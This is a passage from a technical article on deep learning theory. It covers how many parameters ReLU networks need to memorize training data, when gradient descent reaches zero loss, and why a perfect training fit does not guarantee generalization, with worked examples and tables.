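which rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at z = 1. Applying φ to its own output i times gives a graph of 2ⁱ straight pieces, alternately rising and falling. A binary fraction lies on a falling piece exactly when its i-th digit is 1. To find out which kind of piece it is, the network carries two copies of the number, one slightly larger than the other. On a falling piece, the copy that started out smaller ends up larger.

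Take w = 5, which is 101 in binary. Dividing by 8 gives 0.625, and the two copies start 1/32 and 1/16 above that.

| Times φ applied | Smaller copy | Larger copy | Difference | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65625 | 0.6875 | | |
| 1 | 0.6875 | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.75 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

A ReLU turns the negative difference into 0, and multiplying the others by 16 and 4 turns them into 1.

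The block size S controls the depth. Finding the block takes three layers for each of the N/S blocks, and reading takes about three layers for each of the S log₂ R digits of u, so larger blocks shorten the search but lengthen the reading. If 1/δ, r and C grow no faster than some power of N, log R is of order log N. Blocks of about √(N/log N) examples then keep both the search and the reading to order √(N log N) layers. The width is constant, so P is also of order √(N log N), plus d weights for the projection. This is within a factor of √(log N) of the lower bound.

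However, the constants are large. The 50,000 cropped images of CIFAR-10 have pixel values between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/255, so distinct images are at least 1/255 apart, and each integer part needs 55 binary digits. With blocks of 57 images, the network has about 12,000 layers of 12 units each, or about 1.9 million parameters. The simple network with two hidden layers described earlier has 152,354. Vardi and colleagues chose simplicity over good constants and expect that a width of 3 would be enough, but the √N scaling has little practical value at this size.

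The same method works for numerical targets if small errors are acceptable. We divide the range of targets into intervals of length ε and treat each interval as a class. The number of parameters then grows only with log(1/ε), so real targets require N parameters only when the fit must be exact.

### Precision of the weights

An architecture with P weights of B bits each has at most 2^(PB) settings. To fit all 2ᴺ ways of labelling N inputs with two classes, it needs at least 2ᴺ settings, so

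PB ≥ N.

If P is about √N, B must be about √N too. For example, storing a million arbitrary labels in a thousand weights requires a thousand bits per weight. Vardi and colleagues prove a slightly more general bound, which also allows the pattern of connections to vary and adds a term of order P log P to the left-hand side.

So the construction reduces the number of weights, but not the storage they need. At ordinary precision, the number of weights must grow in proportion to N. Random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, in ten classes, contain 166,097 bits. With 32 bits per weight, no fixed architecture with fewer than 5,191 weights can fit every possible labelling of these images.

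The large weights also can't be rounded. In the example above, changing w from 5 to 4 changes the third label from 1 to 0. For the CIFAR-10 images, each u has 57 × 55 = 3,135 binary digits, but standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps only 53 significant binary digits. Vardi and colleagues left open whether gradient descent can find a network that fits N examples with far fewer than N parameters.

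The weights can have fewer bits if there are more of them. If each weight may have about B bits, for any B up to √N, we can split the training set into N/B² groups of B² examples. The construction fits each group with about B weights of about B bits, and chaining the resulting networks together gives about N/B parameters in all. By the counting argument, this is the fewest possible, up to logarithmic factors. Using more than √N bits per weight would not reduce the number further, because the P² bound on the VC dimension holds at any precision.

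### Width and depth

Only deep networks can make this saving. If N points in a row are labelled 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, a function that fits them needs at least N − 1 straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer of W units has at most W + 1 pieces along a line, so W must be at least N − 2. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* shows that a network with two hidden layers of widths W₁ and W₂ cannot fit every training set if 2W₁W₂ + W₂ + 2 is less than N. There are W₁W₂ weights between those two layers alone, so the parameter count is still of order N. With L hidden layers of width W, the number of pieces can reach (W + 1)ᴸ, so a deeper network can have enough pieces with far fewer than N parameters.

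Vardi and colleagues also built networks for a fixed depth L of up to √N. These have about N/L parameters, which again matches the VC bound up to logarithmic factors. Yang and Yang (2026) made both width and depth adjustable. For a fixed input dimension, their networks satisfy

W²L² log W ≤ constant × N (log(1/δ) + log C).

For a network of width W and depth L to fit N examples, WL has to be about √N, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of parameters is about W²L, or W√N, so narrow, deep networks need the fewest parameters. For a million examples, WL is about 1,000, so a network of width 10 and depth 100 has about 10,000 parameters, while one of width 100 and depth 10 has about 100,000.

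Extra width helps because the network can read several digits at once. Bartlett and colleagues' network reads k digits in one step by testing all 2ᵏ possible values in parallel. Yang and Yang's network processes whole groups of examples this way, so adding one example to each group roughly doubles the width and cuts the depth by somewhat more than half.

They also proved that W²L² must be at least of order N log C/(log N + log C). This lower bound matches the upper bound up to a constant factor if 1/δ and C both grow like powers of N and the network is wide enough for log W to be of order log N. With only two classes, the bounds still differ by a logarithmic factor.

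### Inputs that lie very close together

The construction stores log₂ R digits for each input, and R grows as δ shrinks. If inputs may be extremely close together, this storage cancels the whole saving in parameters. Siegel showed that every ReLU architecture has this limitation. If N inputs may be closer together than e^(−cN), for a certain constant c, an architecture needs at least N/6 parameters to fit every such set of inputs under every labelling.

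In the proof, the inputs lie on a fine grid along a line. They form N/2 pairs of neighbouring grid points, with one point in each pair labelled 1 and the other 0. A network with hidden layers of widths w₁, …, w_L changes sign at most 3(2w₁)(2w₂)…(2w_L) times along the line, so each setting of the weights can fit only a limited number of the possible choices of pairs. A finer grid allows more choices, so fitting them all requires more settings that behave differently. Warren's lemma bounds the number of such settings for a network with P parameters. When the grid is exponentially fine, this bound is large enough only if P is at least N/6.

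Digital photographs are far from this regime, since two distinct images with 8-bit pixels differ by at least 1/255 of the brightness range in at least one pixel. For values of δ between these extremes, the exact number of parameters needed is still unknown. For example, if δ is e^(−N^(3/4)), Yang and Yang prove that at least order N^(3/4) parameters are needed, while their construction uses order N^(7/8).

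### Labels that hold in a ball around each example

So far the network only has to be right at the training inputs. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) examines how many parameters a network needs to give the right label everywhere within some distance of each training input. The distance is expressed as a fraction ρ of half the smallest gap between two examples with different labels. At ρ = 1 the balls around the closest such pair touch, and no continuous function can give the right label throughout both.

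About √N parameters are still enough for very small balls, with ρ up to 1/(5N√d). Between that value and 1/(5√d), the bound rises as N d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2), if the network is allowed to fail on an arbitrarily small part of each ball. It reaches about N at the upper end of that range. For larger ρ it is about N d² ρ⁴, which approaches N d² as ρ approaches 1. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, the two thresholds are about 0.00000008 and 0.004, so the √N saving applies only to balls of negligible size.

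Part of this increase is unavoidable, because the first hidden layer can no longer consist of a single unit. A layer with m units responds to at most m directions in the input space, and moving an input in any other direction leaves the output unchanged. Suppose one example with label 0 lies at the origin, and one example with label 1 lies at distance 1 along each of the d axes. Half the smallest gap is ½, so the balls have radius ρ/2. When everything is projected onto the m directions, the squared lengths of the d axis points add up to at most m, so at least one of them has length at most √(m/d). If that is less than ρ, its projected ball overlaps the one around the origin, and the network gives the same output to two points that need different labels. So m must be at least ρ²d.

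For ρ = ½ and d = 2,352, the first hidden layer needs at least 588 units, with about 1.4 million weights in total. This is a worst case, and a real collection of images may need fewer. For larger ρ and N much larger than d, the known constructions use far more parameters than Kim and colleagues' lower bound requires.

### Data with structure

All these bounds concern the hardest training set and labelling. Natural data are often much easier to fit. If a flat boundary separates two classes, one unit with d weights and a bias can classify every example, however many there are.

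Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2024), in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, extended this idea to classes with more complicated boundaries. They cover each class with balls centred on some of its examples. A ball may be large if the other class is far away, but must be small near the boundary between the classes. Let M₁ and M₂ be the numbers of balls for the two classes, δ the smallest distance between centres of different classes, and r the radius of a ball around the origin that contains all the data. Their algorithm then builds an interpolating network with two hidden layers of threshold units. The number of units is of order

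M₁ + (r/δ) log(2M₁M₂) + rω,

where ω measures how large the pieces of each class inside the balls are compared with the distance to the other class. The number of examples does not appear. Adding a million more examples inside the existing balls, without enlarging those pieces, leaves the bound unchanged. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and succeeds with high probability.

With random labels, examples of different classes are mixed together, and each may need its own ball. M₁ is then the number of examples in one class, and the bound is slightly worse than linear in N. The method therefore saves parameters only when nearby examples tend to share a label.

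*Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen, 2026) adapts the result to image networks whose output stays the same when the picture shifts. Such a network must give shifted copies of a picture the same label, so it cannot fit every labelling of distinct inputs, however large it is. The paper's version of the covering therefore treats shifted copies as the same point.

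The table lists the sizes for fully connected networks. "About" means up to constant and logarithmic factors, and "separated" means that 1/δ grows no faster than a power of N. In the rows for separated inputs, d is at most of order √N.

| Inputs and targets | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any distinct inputs, exact real targets | At least N; order N is enough | Yang and Yang |
| Any distinct inputs, two labels | At least (N − 1)/2; order N is enough | Sontag, Siegel |
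| Separated inputs, finitely many labels | About √N | Vardi and colleagues |
| The same, with B ≤ √N bits per weight | About N/B | Vardi and colleagues |
| The same, with depth L ≤ √N | About N/L | Vardi and colleagues |
| Inputs closer than e^(−cN), two labels | At least N/6 | Siegel |
| Labels hold in balls, ρ above 1/(5√d) | About N d² ρ⁴ is enough | Kim and colleagues |
| Two classes that a few balls cover | Depends on the balls, not on N | Dirksen and colleagues |

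## Why do interpolating networks minimise the training loss, and does training find them?

Squared loss is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every output equals its target. If an architecture can interpolate a training set, the parameter settings that minimise the loss are therefore exactly the interpolating ones. Whether training reaches them depends on the size of the network. Gradient descent provably drives the loss to zero in very wide networks, but with fewer hidden units than examples, even deciding whether an exact fit exists can be extremely hard.

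### Zero loss and exact fit

Squared errors are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and a setting that misses any target even slightly has a positive loss. By the constructions above, a wide enough network can interpolate any training set with distinct inputs, so its lowest possible loss is zero. The argument works for any loss that is zero when the output equals the target and positive otherwise, such as the absolute error.

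Minimising the training loss does not give an interpolating fit if no parameter setting interpolates the data. For the three points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the straight line with the lowest squared loss is flat at height 1/3 and misses all three targets.

### When the lowest loss is not an exact fit

Contradictory data raise the minimum above zero. In the earlier example of one input with targets 0 and 1, an output of z gives an average loss of (z − 0.5)² + 0.25, which cannot fall below 0.25. In general, the best output for a repeated input is the mean of its targets. Minimising squared loss then amounts to interpolating a smaller training set, in which one example with the mean target replaces each group of copies. Cross-entropy on the same pair is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.5, where the loss is 0.69. (Language models face this too, because the same opening words have different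 continuations in the training text.)

If a network can classify every training example correctly, cross-entropy has no minimum, because it keeps falling towards zero as the output weights grow. But a low enough loss still guarantees that every example is classified correctly. When the network misclassifies an example, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.5, which adds at least 0.693/N to the average loss over N examples. An average below 0.693/N, or about 0.000014 for 50,000 examples, therefore means there are no mistakes.

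Weight decay also moves the minimum off the data. This common technique adds a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the squared parameters, to keep the weights small. Take the network f(x) = wx and a single example with input 1 and target 1. Training then minimises

(w − 1)² + λw².

The derivative, 2(w − 1) + 2λw, is zero at w = 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.01, the output is about 0.990 instead of 1. The same happens in larger networks. At an interpolating setting, the squared loss has zero gradient, but the penalty's gradient is nonzero unless every parameter is zero. Moving the parameters slightly towards zero therefore lowers the total. If λ is small, the errors are small, and a classifier may still get every class right.

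### The shape of the solution set

Interpolation means solving N equations, one for each example, in P unknowns, the network's parameters. When the equations are linear and independent, each one removes a dimension from the set of solutions, so two equations in three unknowns leave a line. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that the same count holds for networks with smooth activation functions. If P exceeds N, the interpolating parameter settings, if any exist, form a smooth surface of dimension P − N, though the targets may first need an arbitrarily small change.

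For example, the network f(x) = abx has two parameters. With one training example, input 1 and target 1, the loss is (ab − 1)². It is zero on the smooth curve ab = 1, which has dimension 2 − 1 = 1. If the target were 0, the solutions would be the lines a = 0 and b = 0, which do not form a smooth curve at the origin because they cross there. With a target of 0.001, the solutions form a smooth curve again. By Sard's theorem, the set of target lists that cause such crossings has zero volume.

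Cooper also showed that solutions exist if the last hidden layer has at least N units and the activation function is a smoothed version of ReLU. The network with 50,000 hidden units for CIFAR-10 has 117,700,001 parameters, so with one output its solution set has dimension 117,650,001. With q outputs there are qN equations, so the dimension is P − qN.

The loss near a solution depends on the Jacobian J, a matrix with N rows and P columns. Each entry is the rate at which one training output changes with one parameter. A small step Δ away from a solution changes the outputs by about JΔ, so the loss rises from zero to about

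(1/N) |JΔ|².

For almost all targets, J has rank N at every solution, meaning that its rows are linearly independent. The loss then curves upwards in N directions and has zero curvature in the other P − N. The rank can be lower for special targets. For example, if every target equals c, a network with output bias c and all other parameters zero interpolates, but its Jacobian has rank one.

In the two-parameter example, the curvature across the solution curve is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 32 at (4, ¼). Along a direction of curvature c, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to a minimum by 1 − ηc, so the distance shrinks only if c is below 2/η. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle near (1, 1) but normally not near (4, ¼). Step size therefore affects which solution training reaches, and hence the predictions on new inputs.

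Some moves along the solution set leave the whole function unchanged, such as doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Other moves change the function only at inputs outside the training set, such as changing the coefficient c of ReLU(x − 2) in the earlier example.

Cooper's theorem describes only the points of zero loss. It does not rule out other points where gradient descent can stop, such as the network with dead units described earlier.

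### Networks with too few parameters

The earlier dimension argument shows that a network with fewer than N parameters cannot fit every list of N real-valued targets. It can fit almost none of them, because the lists of outputs it can produce have zero volume in N-dimensional space. A random list of targets is therefore one it can fit with probability zero.

Class labels are different, because they come from a short list of values. The function

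f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

comes from a network with seven parameters. It outputs exactly 0 below x = 0 and exactly 1 above x = 1. It therefore fits a million examples if one class lies below 0 and the other above 1, and small changes to the inputs do not spoil the fit.

Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2023), in *On Non-Approximability of Zero Loss Global L^2 Minimizers by Gradient Descent*, argue that underparametrised ReLU networks have no parameter setting that gives zero loss when the inputs are generic, meaning random and unstructured. The claim therefore doesn't cover clustered data like those in the example. But it is still too strong for class labels, because the networks of Vardi and colleagues fit arbitrary labels on any separated inputs exactly, with about √N parameters up to logarithmic factors.

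### Explicit minimisers and the effect of depth

Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, give formulas for zero-loss settings of deep networks, with no training involved. They assume that the inputs have more than N dimensions, that every hidden layer is as wide as the input, and that no input is a weighted sum of the others. A single linear layer can then fit the data. Put the inputs in the columns of a matrix X and the targets in a row y. The weights

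w = y(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

satisfy wX = y. For the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) with targets 1 and 5, the formula gives w = (1, 4, 0).

The hidden layers only have to pass the inputs on without losing information. With ReLU, large biases are enough to do this, as in the deeper networks built earlier. For other activation functions, Chen and Moore squeeze the data into a region where the function is invertible, then undo the function's effect in the next layer.

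They call a deep network "massive overkill" for such data. CIFAR-10 does not meet their assumptions because it has 50,000 images with only 2,352 numbers each. The triangular construction described earlier covers that case.

Their simple setting makes it easier to see how depth can obstruct gradient descent. If r is the list of N errors (output minus target), the gradient of the squared loss is

(2/N) Jᵀr.

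When J has rank N, the gradient is zero only if r is zero, so gradient descent can stop only at an exact fit. When the rank is lower, the gradient can be zero while some errors remain.

In a network with one hidden layer and a smooth, strictly increasing activation function, J has full rank on such data unless all the output weights are zero. Each further layer adds ways for J to lose rank. If one ReLU layer outputs zero for every training example, the later layers receive the same input for every example, so all rows of J are equal and its rank is at most one.

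How much this matters depends on the activation function. With smooth, strictly increasing functions, J has full rank as long as every weight matrix after the first does. The parameter settings where one of those matrices lacks full rank have zero volume, and Chen and Moore point out that gradient descent with finite steps will almost surely miss them. With ReLU, however, the settings that produce a dead layer have positive volume.

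Depth can also slow training without any loss of rank. The gradient for an early layer contains a product of up to L slopes of the activation function. If each slope is 0.1, ten layers shrink the gradient by a factor of ten billion. Chen and Moore leave open how often these problems arise in practice.

### Why very wide networks reach zero loss

Gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to find the global minimum of a function with many local minima. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, notes that gradient descent often finds interpolating networks in practice. Proofs that it must do so rely on the Jacobian.

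Suppose the steps are so small that training time s is effectively continuous. Writing 𝓛 for the squared loss, we have

d𝓛/ds = −(4/N²) rᵀJJᵀr.

If the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ stays above some number μ > 0, the right-hand side is at most −(4μ/N)𝓛. The loss after time s is then at most

𝓛(0) e^(−4μs/N),

so it falls to zero exponentially fast. Chen and Muñoz Ewald prove this for networks of any depth.

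They also give an example without such a lower bound. A model with one parameter θ outputs θ/(θ² + 1), and the target is 0. The model fits exactly at θ = 0. But if training starts above θ = 1, it keeps increasing θ forever, and the output approaches 0 without reaching it.

Great width keeps the eigenvalue away from zero. Consider a network with one hidden layer of W units,

f(x) = (1/√W) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x),

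where σ is smooth and each aⱼ is 1 or −1 at random. The output changes with the weights of any one unit at a rate of order 1/√W. If all W units move by about 1/√W in helpful directions, their effects add up to a change of order 1. With a million units, each moves by only about 0.001. Moves this small hardly change J, so JJᵀ stays close to its starting value. Researchers call this matrix the neural tangent kernel. The network then behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters.

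Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, derive a condition for an interpolating setting to exist near the starting point. Let μ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ at the start, |r₀| the length of the initial list of errors, and K the most that J can change per unit of distance in parameter space. It is enough that

K |r₀| ≤ μ₀/4.

As the network widens, K shrinks and μ₀ approaches a fixed value. If that value is positive, the condition holds once the network is wide enough. The value is close to zero when two inputs are nearly identical.

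The first proofs required extremely wide networks. Misiakiewicz and Montanari report that a 2018 proof by Du and colleagues needed on the order of N⁶/μ₀⁴ units in a network with one hidden layer. For 50,000 examples, N⁶ alone is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. By 2020, other researchers needed only Wd of order N², which is about a million units for the cropped CIFAR-10 images, ignoring constants. A 2021 proof reduced Wd to order N log N, or about 230 units, using a special scaling and choice of starting weights. The N log N bound is close to the minimum, because fitting arbitrary real targets takes at least N parameters. But these later bounds also rely on assumptions about the input distribution that photographs may not satisfy.

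Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* that both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of examples, can make the loss of a deep ReLU classifier as small as desired. The required width W is polynomial in N, the depth L and 1/φ, where φ is the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels. Inputs with the same label may be arbitrarily close. For cross-entropy, the width must also grow in proportion to 1/ε to reach a loss of ε. The proof uses extremely small steps, of order 1/(N³L⁹W). For 50,000 examples and three hidden layers, that is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹/W.

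### Relaxing the assumptions

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reports that Ji and Telgarsky reduced the required width in 2020 to a power of log N for two-layer ReLU networks with logistic loss (cross-entropy with two classes). A network that narrow has too few parameters to fit arbitrary labels when N is large, so the result relies on classes that are easy to separate.

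Near-linear behaviour is unrealistic because the hidden units of real networks change substantially during training, so other work drops this assumption. In *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, Petit and Poon (2026) prove that if training converges in the limit of infinitely many hidden units, it converges to a global minimum. They do not prove that it converges.

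*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers many kinds of finite network, including the transformers used in current language models. The activation functions must be smooth, and one layer must have more units than N times the number of outputs. Under these conditions, gradient descent from almost every starting point reaches a region where the gradient is smaller than a chosen tolerance. Wang also shows that, outside a set of zero volume, every point with exactly zero gradient is a global minimum.

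Together, these two results do not prove that the loss goes to zero, because a small gradient does not imply a small loss. The formula for the gradient implies that the loss is at most N/(4μ) times the squared length of the gradient. With 50,000 examples, μ = 0.01 and a gradient of length 0.001, this bound is 1.25, which is too large to be useful if the targets are 0 and 1. Wang's theorem guarantees that μ is positive at every step but allows it to shrink during training.

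In *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024) proved a theorem that seems to contradict the proofs for wide networks. As ReLU networks grow, the probability that stochastic gradient descent or popular variants such as Adam reach the lowest possible loss tends to zero. In a large network with random starting weights, some units in the first layer are almost certain to output zero for every possible input, and training never changes them. If the lowest possible loss is positive and the network has at least three such units, making them active could always lower the loss, so the network has not reached the minimum.

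The theorem therefore assumes that the lowest possible loss is above zero. It also assumes distinct inputs, and a wide enough network can fit any fixed set of distinct inputs exactly. So as the width grows, the theorem applies only if the training set grows too. Do and colleagues stress that training may still reach a loss close to the minimum.

### Why exact training can still be hard

Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete*, studied how hard it is to decide whether a given network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can fit a given training set exactly. They proved that this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The problems that reduce to solving such a system form the class ∃R. This class contains NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions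 a computer can check quickly, and most researchers believe that ∃R is strictly larger than NP.

The problem is this hard even with two inputs, two outputs and 13 different targets. One reason is that an exact fit may require irrational weights even when all the data are whole numbers, so rounding the weights to any number of digits makes the fit inexact. With a single output, the problem is in NP.

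This does not conflict with the convergence proofs, because the hard cases have more examples than hidden units, and the network is small enough that whether a fit exists depends on the details of the data. If the hidden layer has at least N units and the data contain no contradictions, an exact fit always exists, and solving the triangular system for the weights takes only about N² arithmetic operations. With two inputs, the widths in the proofs for squared loss described above also exceed N for all but tiny training sets.

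Hardness also concerns only the worst case and a loss of exactly zero. Gradient descent may still succeed on ordinary data, and Bertschinger and colleagues leave open whether fitting within a small tolerance is easier.

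## Does a perfect fit guarantee anything about other inputs?

A perfect fit alone guarantees nothing about other inputs. For any finite training set, some network fits every example and is wrong on almost every new input, so a guarantee needs a further assumption. The classical assumption is a limit on how many different functions the network can represent, but it does not hold for networks that can fit random labels. A limit on how fast the function changes gives a guarantee, but only near the training inputs.

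### Two fits to the same four points

The network worked out earlier for exclusive or was

f(x) = 2 ReLU(t − 0.5) − 4 ReLU(t − 1.5) + 2 ReLU(t − 2.5), with t = x₁ + 2x₂.

Its thresholds were an arbitrary choice. If we move them to −1, 0, 1 and 2 and solve the triangular system again, the output weights are 0, 1, −1 and −1, which gives

g(x) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2).

Most thresholds now coincide with the projection before them, which does no harm because a ReLU outputs zero at its threshold.

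| Input | t | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 6 | 0 | −3 |

Both networks have the same architecture and zero training loss, but their outputs differ at the centre of the square and outside it. The four examples give no reason to prefer either network.

Winckelman and Foucart (2026), in *A Different Perspective on Out-of-Sample Generalization*, wanted to guarantee that the error at every input in a region is at most a fixed multiple of the largest training error, plus terms for noise in the targets and for the best error the family of functions could achieve. They show that this is impossible if two functions in the family agree at every training input and differ somewhere else. For any input outside the smallest convex region around the training inputs, adding one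 hidden ReLU unit can change a network's output there without changing it at any training input, as the term c ReLU(x − 2) does in the earlier example.

Keeping the weights small does not remove the problem, because for training inputs on a sphere of radius 1, the extra unit needs parameters whose squares add up to only 2. Winckelman and Foucart recovered a guarantee for networks with one-dimensional inputs by imposing special inequalities on the parameters, but they leave higher dimensions open.

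### A network that is wrong almost everywhere

Three ReLU units can make a narrow spike:

s(z) = [ReLU(z + ε) − 2 ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − ε)] / ε.

This function is 1 at z = 0, falls to 0 at a distance ε on either side, and stays at 0 beyond that. Now take any network h, good or bad, and project the training inputs to distinct numbers tᵢ = a · xᵢ as before. Add one spike per example:

F(x) = h(x) + Σᵢ (yᵢ − h(xᵢ)) s(a · x − tᵢ).

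If ε is no larger than the smallest gap between projections, only the i-th spike is nonzero at xᵢ. So F(xᵢ) = h(xᵢ) + yᵢ − h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and F fits the data exactly. Away from the spikes, F equals h. The construction adds 3N hidden units.

Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 above 0.5 and 0 below it. Let h be a network that reverses these labels, with a steep drop from 1 to 0 centred on 0.5. With 1,000 training examples and ε equal to one billionth, the spikes cover at most two millionths of the interval. F then has zero training error but is wrong on at least 99.9998% of new inputs. With more input dimensions, each spike becomes a thin slab, and the fraction of any bounded region covered by the slabs still approaches zero as ε does.

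The same construction can also produce a network with low test error. If h is the correct rule and some training labels are wrong, F fits the wrong labels and is still right almost everywhere. A network that fits its training set perfectly can therefore have nearly the best possible test error or nearly the worst.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce slopes of a billion, so F is a poor model of trained networks. But F's existence means that any guarantee about other inputs must depend on something besides the perfect fit.

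### Training on random labels

Ordinary training on labels that contain no pattern can also reach a perfect fit that is useless for prediction. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2016 by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random choice from the ten classes, then running stochastic gradient descent with the same settings as for the true labels. They did the same with ImageNet and its 1,000 classes. These runs used no weight decay or other explicit measures against overfitting.

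| Network and data | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Small Inception (an image network), CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
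| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet. The network with three hidden layers fitted both sets of labels perfectly, but it did better than chance on new images only when trained on the true labels. The architecture, images, training method and training accuracy were the same in both runs, so they cannot by themselves explain why the network generalised in one run and not the other.

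Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise, and the training loss started falling sooner on these than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images lie farther apart than photographs of the same class. On ImageNet, even with weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the network reached 91.18% training accuracy on random labels.

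### Bounds based on flexibility

Suppose we fix a function before drawing the training set. By an inequality that Hoeffding proved in 1963, its training error and true risk differ by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For K functions, the probability that any of them has such a gap is at most K times larger. So with probability at least 1 − δ, all K functions have a gap of at most

√(log(2K/δ) / (2N)).

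The trained network is one of the K functions, so the bound applies to it whichever one training produces. A bound that holds for every function in a class at once is called a uniform convergence bound.

K is enormous for large networks. The network with three hidden layers in the table has 1,735,178 parameters, which at 32 bits each have 2 to the power 55,525,696 possible settings. With 50,000 images, the bound on the gap is about 19.6, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.9 billion images.

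The VC dimension V gives a version that also works for infinitely many functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues trace the underlying theorem to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971. In its modern form, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in a two-class architecture satisfies

true risk ≤ training error + C √((V + log(1/δ)) / N),

where C is a constant. The bound is useful when N is much larger than V. But an architecture that can fit every labelling of the N training inputs has V of at least N, so the square root is at least 1.

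Improving the constant in the bound would not make it useful. If the labels are fair coin flips, every function has a true risk of ½, but the network still reaches zero training error. A bound that holds for every source of data must therefore allow a gap of at least ½ between training error and true risk, so it cannot guarantee a lower error than random guessing would give.

Rademacher complexity, a more refined measure, has the same problem. It is the average, over random labels of 1 and −1, of how closely the best function in the class can match them. If the class can fit every labelling, this average is 1, its maximum. Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to uniform stability, which measures how much the trained function can change when one training example does. Uniform stability does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish between the two runs in their experiment.

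In the experiment, training found the fits to random labels, so the functions it can reach are also too varied for a useful guarantee, even if they are only a small part of what the architecture can represent. The theorems remain true, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, but these networks don't meet the condition for a useful guarantee. A network can still generalise without one.

When labels are noisy, as in the earlier example of flipped labels, an interpolating network's true risk exceeds its training error by at least q, the lowest achievable error, however large N is. No bound can therefore guarantee that this gap goes to zero, but a bound of 6% would still be informative when q is 5%. Sterkenburg and colleagues go too far in concluding that bounds on the gap are vacuous. Combined with the VC bound, this minimum gap also implies that V must be at least about q²N/C², so an architecture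 that keeps interpolating noisy data has to grow in proportion to the data.

### Bounds that take training into account

After 2016, researchers tried replacing the parameter count in generalisation bounds with quantities measured on the trained network, such as how far its weights had moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When the networks were trained with batches of one example, the test error fell like N^(−0.43) as the number of training examples N grew, but the bounds rose like N^0.68. Ten times as much data divided the test error by about 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by about 4.8. This problem was less severe with larger batches.

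They then proved that, for some problems, no refinement of this kind can succeed. Their simplest example is a linear classifier with labels 1 and −1. Each input has a few coordinates that reveal the label and D coordinates of random noise, with D much larger than N. One pass of gradient descent gives weights that point the right way on the informative coordinates, plus a weighted sum of all the noise in the training set. Multiply the output by the correct label, so that positive means right:

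- on a new input, the informative part contributes 4 and the noise almost nothing, for a total of about 4;
- on a training input, the noise matches its own copy in the weights and adds about 32, for a total of 36;
- on a training input with the sign of its noise reversed, the noise subtracts 32, for a total of −28.

The classifier is right on nearly all new inputs but wrong on every example in the reversed training set. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed set is as likely to occur as the original. A two-sided uniform bound must limit the difference between training error and true risk for every function in the class on every typical dataset. On the reversed set, this classifier has an error of 1 and a true risk near 0, so the bound must be close to 1. Even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all with test error below ε, the tightest possible bound is at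 least 1 − ε.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training example onto the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every one of the new points. They conjecture that trained networks are simple on a large scale, with tiny irregularities around the training data that rarely affect new inputs.

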